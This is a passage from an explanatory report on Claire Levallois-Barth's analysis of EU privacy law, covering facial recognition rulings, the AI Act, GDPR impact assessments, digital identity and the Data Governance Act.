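An organisation needs an exception to this prohibition, such as explicit consent, the protection of someone's vital interests, or a substantial public interest with a specific basis in EU or national law. Consent alone is never enough, because the use must also be strictly necessary and proportionate to its purpose, and the organisation must carry out an impact assessment. Levallois-Barth sums up minimisation as asking whether there is a less intrusive way to achieve the same goal.

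A separate EU directive covers the police and criminal courts. They may use biometric data only where this is absolutely necessary, and with safeguards. In addition, a law must authorise the use, someone's vital interests must be at stake, or the person must have manifestly made the data public. Consent is not on this list because people are rarely free to refuse the police.

She distinguishes three uses of the technology:

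| Use | What the system does | Her assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Checks that a person is who they claim to be, for example to unlock a phone | Few legal problems, because people usually know about it and the data usually stay on a device or card |
| Identification | Searches for one person among many in a database | Needs more vigilance, because it can become extremely intrusive |
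| Individualisation | Follows a person or analyses their emotions without finding out their name | Usually happens without the person's knowledge |

Advertisers defend individualisation by saying that they quickly anonymise the data and keep no record of the face. This defence is weak when a shop follows customers from aisle to aisle, because the system must recognise the same face each time. The French court that ruled against JCDecaux's phone tracking found that this kind of linking was incompatible with anonymity. Advertisers have a better case if a camera only estimates a passer-by's age and sex to choose an advertisement. The European Data Protection Board does not treat that as biometric identification, as long as the system creates no template that could single the person out.

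### The high schools in Nice and Marseille

Her example of proportionality is an experiment that the Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur region planned at the entrances of two high schools, one in Nice and one in Marseille, to make entry faster and more secure. Only pupils who agreed would take part, and minors would also need their parents' permission. The agreement for the trial stated that refusal would not affect a pupil's rights or duties at the school.

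The region thus had a legitimate purpose and, on paper, an exception to the prohibition. But in October 2019 the CNIL concluded that the plan was neither necessary nor proportionate, especially as most of the pupils were minors and less intrusive means were available. Levallois-Barth agrees, and says that badges or additional guards would have been enough.

The administrative court in Marseille annulled the region's decision on 27 February 2020. It found that the region had no power to organise entry checks, which are the job of the head teachers, and had not shown that badges would be inadequate. It also rejected the pupils' consent. Because the schools have authority over the pupils, the court said, a signature on a form did not sufficiently guarantee that they or their parents consented freely and with proper information (translated in Christakis, Bannelier and colleagues, 2022, *Mapping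 the Use of Facial Recognition in Public Spaces in Europe*). The court did not rule that pupils can never consent, or say what would have been enough.

Regulators have raised one or both of the same objections in other school cases. The Swedish authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor (about 20,000 euros) for using facial recognition to record attendance, holding that pupils depend too heavily on their school to consent freely. In Scotland, North Ayrshire council introduced face scans for paying in nine school canteens in 2021 and said that 97% of the children or parents had agreed. The British regulator objected that the system was not necessary or proportionate, though it did not publicly dispute the consent. High approval doesn't answer that objection, because pupils can pay for lunch just as well with a card.

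Consent has worked better where people could easily refuse. Christakis and colleagues describe a trial at Lyon airport in which the CNIL accepted consent as the legal basis, provided passengers could switch to the ordinary route at any stage without major inconvenience. Levallois-Barth's three categories are only a first guide to the risk. Controlling entry to a building is normally among the less intrusive uses, but the school plan was unlawful because of its setting.

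### Police use

Levallois-Barth does not want to ban the police from using facial recognition. She says it can be "very useful" when officers know that armed people may attend a protest at a particular time and place. She rejects using it constantly on the entire population of a region to prevent shoplifting.

Her example of acceptable use is more contentious than she suggests, because a system that looks for a few armed people at a protest has to scan the faces of everyone else there, and some of them may stay away next time. She also mentions a similar British case, brought by Ed Bridges, a campaigner whose face South Wales Police had probably scanned on a shopping street and at a protest outside an arms fair. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal in London found the use unlawful, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and because the force had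 not done enough to check the software for racial or sexual bias. She reports both points, but the judges also accepted that the two deployments had been proportionate, so the ruling supports her view that limited use can be legitimate if the rules are clear.

Levallois-Barth worries more about surveillance building up gradually. People know that there are cameras in the street, but not that someone has since added facial or behavioural recognition. Human rights law, the GDPR, the police directive and the CNIL provide safeguards, but she calls these "a legal response to an essentially political problem". A regulator normally examines one system at a time and asks whether it is proportionate to its purpose, so twenty systems could each pass that test and together make it impossible to cross a city unobserved.

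Events in France have since given this concern some support. In 2023, ahead of the Paris Olympics, Parliament authorised a trial of software that detects events such as crowd surges in surveillance footage. The law excluded facial recognition. By early 2025, after the Games, Parliament had voted to extend the trial, but the Constitutional Council struck down the extension on procedural grounds.

### What the AI Act prohibits and allows

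The AI Act draws a line close to hers. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited the police from using live facial recognition to identify people at a distance in public places, except for three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
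- finding or identifying suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

National law must allow the use, and a judge or independent authority must approve it in advance. In urgent cases the police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. They must also limit how long and where the use takes place, and which people they look for.

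Shoplifting is not on the list of crimes, so the use that Levallois-Barth rejects is illegal. The use in her protest example would be lawful only if the police had evidence of a specific and imminent threat. A general possibility that some demonstrators were armed would probably not be enough.

The Act also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or surveillance cameras. Clearview AI, an American company she mentions, assembled its 3 billion photos this way. The ban on systems that infer emotions covers workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It does not cover shops that analyse customers' faces at the checkout, so those customers depend mainly on the GDPR. The rules on remote identification do not apply to authentication, such as unlocking a phone.

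The Act allows police to search recorded footage under its rules for high-risk systems, which in most cases require approval by a judge or an administrative authority. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that EU legislators agreed in May 2026 on a new timetable for high-risk systems, including biometric ones. The Council adopted the timetable on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

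### Contact-tracing apps

The pandemic raised the same question of whether exceptional surveillance would remain temporary. In April 2020, while the French government was considering its StopCovid app, Levallois-Barth and four colleagues from the chair set out conditions for such measures in I'MTech's *Health crisis, state of emergency* (2020). A measure had to be necessary, proportionate and transparent, use the least intrusive means available, and end with the crisis. They cited the American Patriot Act and France's state of emergency as temporary measures that governments had prolonged or made part of ordinary law.

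She and Meseguer returned to the subject that September in the VP-IP Chair's *COVID-19* (2020). They deliberately took no side on whether to have the apps or how to design them. They mentioned voluntary use only in a quotation about the Swiss app, and anonymisation only as one of the issues the public now discussed. By then the French prime minister had admitted that StopCovid had not achieved the desired results.

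The debate itself pleased them, and they considered it unusually rational and collective. They offer no measure of this. Their remark that the subject is "therefore political" is more convincing, and it anticipates the point she made about facial recognition.

### A right to multiple digital identities

Levallois-Barth is more specific about anonymity in her work on digital identity. She presented it at a conference in Toulouse in December 2019 and published it as an article a year later, according to the VP-IP Chair's *Executive summary #1* (2021). In her own summary in *Calling for the recognition of a right to multiple digital identities* (2020), she proposes a new right to appear under different identities in different settings. People would have to use their official identity only when necessary, and could otherwise choose how much to reveal.

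She bases the proposal on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Strasbourg court has interpreted to include personal autonomy. She also cites a 2019 survey by the chair and the audience research company Médiamétrie, in which 75% of internet users went by a pseudonym on forums, blogs and news sites, and 90% gave their real name when shopping online. Most people, then, already adapt their identity to the setting. Facebook's real-name policy worked against this and led the company to delete the accounts of transgender people and political dissidents, among others.

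In the article, Levallois-Barth describes an "algorithmic digital identity", a partial and distorted picture of a person that companies calculate from pieces of data that may each mean little. A pseudonym gives limited protection against this, because a company can profile an account or a device without knowing its owner's name. She recognises that the GDPR is "only a protective layer" and wants others added.

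The anonymity she has in mind is "relative", because the authorities could still require an internet provider to reveal who wrote a message. The right would therefore protect people from companies and other users much more than from the state. This is her answer to politicians who want to end online anonymity. The right would also have to be balanced against other people's interests and the general interest.

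EU law has since moved partly towards her position. Under the 2024 revision of the EU's digital identity regulation, member states must offer a digital wallet that lets people disclose selected details and create pseudonyms, though services may still demand a legal identity where the law requires it.

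## Her criticism of company self-assessment and of "trust" in EU law

Before the GDPR, a company in France usually had to declare its files of personal data to the CNIL before using them, and needed the CNIL's authorisation for the most sensitive ones. The GDPR ended most of these formalities and instead requires companies to check and prove their own compliance, under the principle of accountability.

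In 2017 Levallois-Barth described this as a continuous management task. A company must keep a register of its processing. It should also list the risks, rank them by probability and seriousness, schedule measures against them, and make sure that staff apply those measures. Companies already did this for risks to themselves, but she considered it new that they also had to do it for risks to the rights of the people whose data they hold.

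She listed several ways to demonstrate compliance: appointing a data protection officer, commissioning audits, following an approved code of conduct, obtaining certification, and carrying out an impact assessment where processing is likely to create a high risk. In her account, the company picks whichever it judges most appropriate. Codes and certification are indeed optional, but the GDPR requires an officer for public bodies and for organisations whose core business involves large-scale monitoring or sensitive data. It also requires an impact assessment whenever a high risk is likely.

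The maximum fine she cited applies to breaches of the basic principles and of people's rights. The maximum is half that for failing to keep a register or carry out an impact assessment.

Certification involves more outside control, because an accredited body or an authority examines the processing before granting a seal. Levallois-Barth coordinated a book on such seals, *Signs of Trust*, which the Chaire Valeurs et Politiques des Informations Personnelles published in 2018. But certification is voluntary, and the European Data Protection Board did not approve the first EU-wide seal until October 2022.

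### Companies as judges of other people's risks

By 2021 she was more critical. In *La fragile définition de l’identité européenne par ses valeurs numériques*, she and Jonathan Keller, then a legal research engineer at Télécom Paris, call accountability a "privatisation of the regulation of fundamental rights" (Keller and Levallois-Barth, 2021).

They argue that an authority that must approve processing can stop it before it harms anyone, whereas under accountability the authority normally checks afterwards. In the meantime, the company defines and measures the risks, although its customers bear many of them. The GDPR requires the company to consider risks to people's "rights and freedoms", but both terms are vague and there is no agreed scale for measuring the risks. An analyst can therefore dismiss or underrate some threats.

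The old system was weaker than this contrast suggests. The CNIL simply filed most declarations, and according to the GDPR's preamble, general notification created paperwork without always improving protection. The loss is more serious for the sensitive files that used to need authorisation.

### The connected-car study

In *Analyse d'Impact relative à la Protection des Données*, Levallois-Barth and Keller (2021) tested four impact assessment methods in detail on Biomem, an imaginary app for a car's entertainment screen. Biomem recognises the faces of passengers, including children, to log them in to their video subscriptions. If the driver switches on location, it also auctions the car's location to advertisers to select content about places along the route. Depending on the version, the app comes from an independent developer, the car maker or the video service, so the company responsible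 for the assessment may also change.

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CNIL | Follows the data from collection to deletion and checks compliance with the regulator's requirements | Classifies threats by IT security and considers only harm to individuals |
| PRIAM, from the French research institute Inria | Suits complex processing by several companies and includes harm to groups and society | Very laborious |
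| BSI, from Germany's cybersecurity agency | Adds financial and reputational risks to the company | Predates the GDPR |
| NIST, from the US standards institute | Adds the company's risks and harm to groups | Designed for American law |

In *Analyse d’Impact relative à la Protection des Données* (2022), Levallois-Barth and Keller found no "miracle method". In their summary, they recommend the CNIL's method for simple processing and PRIAM for describing data flows and risks when several companies are involved.

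The choice of method can affect what an analyst notices. The CNIL classifies threats as unauthorised access to data, unwanted changes and loss. An analyst who relied on that classification alone could miss the app's most obvious threat to privacy, which is an advertiser buying a car's location at auction, because the advertiser is not an intruder. The rest of the CNIL's method should catch this threat, because it also requires the analyst to assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. Levallois-Barth and Keller acknowledge that the four methods cover much the same risks.

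They could not compare Biomem with real cases, because companies treat their completed assessments as business secrets. Their work therefore shows that companies have room to play down risks, but not how often companies do this. The secrecy is also a problem because customers cannot check the assessments either. When the chair presented the report, Levallois-Barth said in Institut Mines-Télécom's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* that impact assessment was "still an empirical approach", based on personal judgements about risk.

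Some of their own advice would leave serious risks out of an assessment. After studying which kinds of harm courts compensate, they conclude that an assessment need only analyse immediate non-material harm, such as damage to someone's reputation. But the GDPR's preamble also lists physical and financial harm. If a violent man uses a car's location history to find his former partner, she is in physical danger, and an assessment should cover that. The advice is also out of date on compensation, because the EU Court of Justice held in December 2023 that fear of misuse after a data breach can itself be damage.

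They also say that Biomem's facial recognition falls under the GDPR's exemption for household activities, because the biometric data stay under the user's exclusive control. The exemption covers the user, but under its preamble, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that supply the means for such activities. In its recommendation on vehicle location data, the CNIL (2026) specifies when the GDPR applies to those suppliers.

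Nokia, Renault, the parts maker Valeo and the consultancy Wavestone co-founded the connected-car chair behind this research. These partners helped define the case and choose the methods, and a Valeo employee co-directed the work. Their involvement may explain the attention to companies' financial risks, including how contracts can shift liability to subcontractors. The researchers still concluded that the GDPR itself needs further work.

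### The checks that remain

Companies have less discretion than the 2021 article implies over whether to carry out an assessment. The European authorities published nine criteria and said that meeting two is normally enough to require an assessment. Biomem meets at least three, since it uses biometric data, children's data and new technology. The CNIL has also published a list of types of processing that always require an assessment.

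Article 36 of the GDPR retains some advance control. If an assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the company's safeguards, the company must consult the authority before it starts. The authority has eight weeks to respond, or fourteen in complex cases, and can prohibit the processing. Advance review can work. The region that planned facial recognition in two high schools sent its impact assessment to the CNIL, which objected before the trial began.

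But the company decides whether a high risk remains. If its analyst underrates the risk, the company also avoids the consultation, so Article 36 does not answer Keller and Levallois-Barth's main objection.

Fines can correct a bad assessment, though often years later. The chat service Discord, which had been operating since 2015, had decided that it did not need an assessment. In November 2022 the CNIL disagreed, given how much data the service handled and how many minors used it, and fined Discord 800,000 euros for this and other breaches.

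Keller and Levallois-Barth also complained that the GDPR, unlike competition law, lacked a clear method for setting fines, and that multinationals could base themselves in a lenient member state. The European Data Protection Board largely dealt with the first complaint in May 2023, when it adopted a common method based on the seriousness of the infringement and the company's turnover. The second complaint still applies, because the data protection authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment usually leads the case.

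As another remedy, their car report proposes letting authorities negotiate settlements, as the US Federal Trade Commission did with Facebook in 2019, when the company agreed to pay 5 billion dollars and change how it was run. A European authority could, for example, require an independent committee to monitor the company and report back. This would address self-assessment more directly than a fine does, but they thought legislators would have to amend the GDPR first.

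### The AI Act and technical standards

Keller and Levallois-Barth had two objections to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021. The first was that it treats software like a physical product. They called the proposal an "unfinished" adaptation of a 2008 regulation on product accreditation and market surveillance. Customs officers can stop a shipment of toasters and test one, but a foreign AI system doesn't pass through customs. They thought investigators could prove illegal use only by searching the premises where a European company keeps its servers.

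This last point was too pessimistic even about the draft, which gave authorities remote access to the data used to train and test high-risk systems. The Act adopted in 2024 keeps that power. It also has separate rules for general-purpose models, which are hard to regulate as products because they have no single intended use.

Otherwise the Act keeps the product approach. The provider of a high-risk system must document it, assess whether it meets the requirements and give it a CE mark, the same mark used on products such as toasters. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the provider makes this assessment itself. The provider may also document reasons for concluding that a listed system is not high-risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task.

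Legislators did add a requirement that public bodies and some private users, including banks that score borrowers, assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. These organisations must send the results to the authority, which improves on the secrecy of GDPR assessments, but they still judge the risks of the systems they want to use.

Their second objection concerns technical standards. Since 1985 EU legislators have often set only the essential requirements for products and left the details to standards bodies. Companies do not have to follow the resulting standards, but those that do are presumed to comply with the law. Keller and Levallois-Barth argue that large companies dominate this work because they can afford the fees and the staff. As a result, they say, the technology with the strongest advocates wins, rather than the best or most effective one. They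 make a similar complaint about public consultations on digital laws, naming only two associations, BEUC and EDRi, as active on behalf of consumers and citizens.

This matters more for AI than for household appliances because a standard for AI can involve a decision about discrimination, even if engineers write it down as a number. For example, a standard for recruitment software might have to set the largest acceptable difference in error rates between men and women.

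The final Act partly addresses this criticism. It requires participants in standardisation to ensure a balanced representation of interests, and lets the Commission write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards, which form part of EU law. None of this gives a small association the money to attend years of meetings. The standards were also late, which was one of the Commission's main reasons for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

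### "Trust" in the Data Governance Act

In November 2020 the Commission proposed the Data Governance Act to encourage companies, public bodies and individuals to share data. Levallois-Barth, Ivan Meseguer and Mark Hunyadi, a philosopher at the Catholic University of Louvain, criticised the draft in the chair's newsletter in March 2021 and in I'MTech's *Data governance* (2021).

They noticed that the draft uses the word "trust" about fifteen times but never defines it, although it defines terms such as "data holder" and "reuse". They inferred its meaning from the rules on data intermediaries, the firms that connect those who hold data with those who want it. Such a firm must remain neutral. If it connects car makers with insurers, for example, it may not use the driving data to design its own insurance. It must also provide the service through a separate legal entity.

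The authors conclude that "trust" here means the security of storage, transmission and transactions, "nothing more, nothing less". Security differs from trust, since a driver may be sure that nobody will steal her data on the way to an insurer and still not trust the insurer to use it fairly. Their argument is less compelling as a criticism of the Act's drafting, because the Act's duties do not depend on a definition of trust. The neutrality rule also deals with conflicts of interest, which go beyond security in the ordinary sense.

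They make a related point about "data altruism", which means giving data for purposes such as medical research without seeking a reward. The draft treats it mainly as a way to reduce the cost of obtaining consent. They think this follows market logic, because "a market exchange is a market exchange, even when it’s free". That seems too sweeping. A patient who gives her records to cancer researchers is not trading with them merely because a standard form makes consent cheaper to collect.

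The Commission had considered compulsory certification for intermediaries but chose notification with later checks. For altruism organisations, it had considered compulsory authorisation but chose optional registration. Levallois-Barth and her co-authors call this very light regulation, with weaker guarantees than even an optional label.

In the explanatory memorandum to its proposal, the Commission argued that certification could cost small firms too much and that the market was not mature enough for it. It expected compulsory notification to keep the benefits of a mandatory system at a lower cost. This is a reasonable answer on intermediaries, since an optional label would not bind firms that did without it. The criticism is stronger on altruism. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred compulsory authorisation because it would create more trust at a similar cost, but it dropped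 this option over concerns about administrative burden and overlap with future laws.

They list four other ways to organise data sharing:

- a European public data service
- a network linking the public services of the member states
- public officers, such as notaries, acting under delegated public authority
- a pool of data that private companies set up and run

The first three would put a public body or officer between the parties, though the authors do not discuss cost or who would supervise them. A public service that handled large amounts of personal data would also need strong protection against police use of that data, a risk Levallois-Barth takes seriously in her work on facial recognition.

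The final Act of 2022, which has applied since September 2023, keeps the Commission's basic choices. It adds an official label for intermediaries once an authority has confirmed their compliance, and requires registered altruism organisations to follow a common rulebook on information and security. It still does not define trust, and it adopts none of the public alternatives as its general model.

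### Her work since 2022

Keller and Levallois-Barth announced in 2021 that they would develop the argument in a chapter called "Confiance et calcul" ("Trust and calculation"), about how legislators use the word "trust" to win public support. The chapter was planned for *La confiance numérique*, a book she was editing with Hunyadi. It is not in the Chaire Valeurs et Politiques des Informations Personnelles's list of articles and chapters through 2024.

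Most of her signed texts since then concern digital identity. *Les acteurs de l’écosystème technique relatifs aux identités numériques* (Levallois-Barth and Laurent, 2024) covers the organisations that supply identities, electronic signatures and wallets. She also returned to individual rights in a 2024 article with Keller on whether people should have a right to alter their own data, and within what limits.

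Her use of "trust" has not always met the standard she set in 2021. In *Marché de la confiance et identité numérique sur les services bancaires*, Levallois-Barth (2023) considers what banks might gain from the EU's digital identity wallet. She writes that certified identity should increase trust by reducing fraud and identity theft. This comes close to equating trust with security, which she had criticised. She thanks two people at BNP Paribas, a former sponsor of her chair, for their help. The article lists her as a member of the data and AI ethics committee of Orange, a current sponsor.

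However, the system she describes involves much more outside control than the GDPR. Wallets must be certified. A bank that wants to issue legally recognised electronic certificates, for example of a customer's account number, must pass an audit at least every two years. It must also register and state its intended use of the wallet before relying on it. Member states must offer a wallet free of charge, which resembles the public alternatives she had proposed for data sharing. She doubts that banks could make money by issuing their own wallets, and asks whether Apple and Google might be better placed.

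### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission's November 2025 proposals would change several of the rules she had criticised. Mayer Brown's *EU Omnibus* (2026) explains that the package has two parts. One simplifies the AI Act, and the other, called the Digital Omnibus, amends the GDPR and consolidates the rules on data sharing.

The Digital Omnibus would introduce a common EU template and method for impact assessments, with EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not require an assessment. This would address the lack of a shared method that she and Keller found in their car study, although companies would still carry out the assessments.

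Other changes would give companies more discretion. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not realistically identify the person, and in practice each organisation would make that judgement first. If it judged wrongly, it might never carry out an impact assessment. The French Sénat (2026) and the think tank Renaissance Numérique, in *Repenser le Digital Omnibus* (2026), oppose changing the definition of personal data. Registration would become voluntary for data intermediaries, so they would no longer have to notify an authority. They could also keep the service functionally separate from their other business without creating a separate legal entity. These rules would be lighter than the ones Levallois-Barth, Hunyadi and Meseguer already considered too weak.

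A separate proposal, Omnibus IV, would exempt more companies from keeping a register of their data processing. The presentation *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* estimates the savings at 66 million euros. In 2017, Levallois-Barth recommended that companies start their compliance work with this register, and a company without one may find it harder to notice risky processing.

The Council and the European Parliament were still negotiating the Digital Omnibus in mid-June 2026, according to Renaissance Numérique. Levallois-Barth does not appear to have published a view of it. Her chair, Chaire VP-IP, covered the wider debate on simplification in its *Newsletter N°26* (2025), but that issue came out two months before the proposal and contains no opinion attributed to her.
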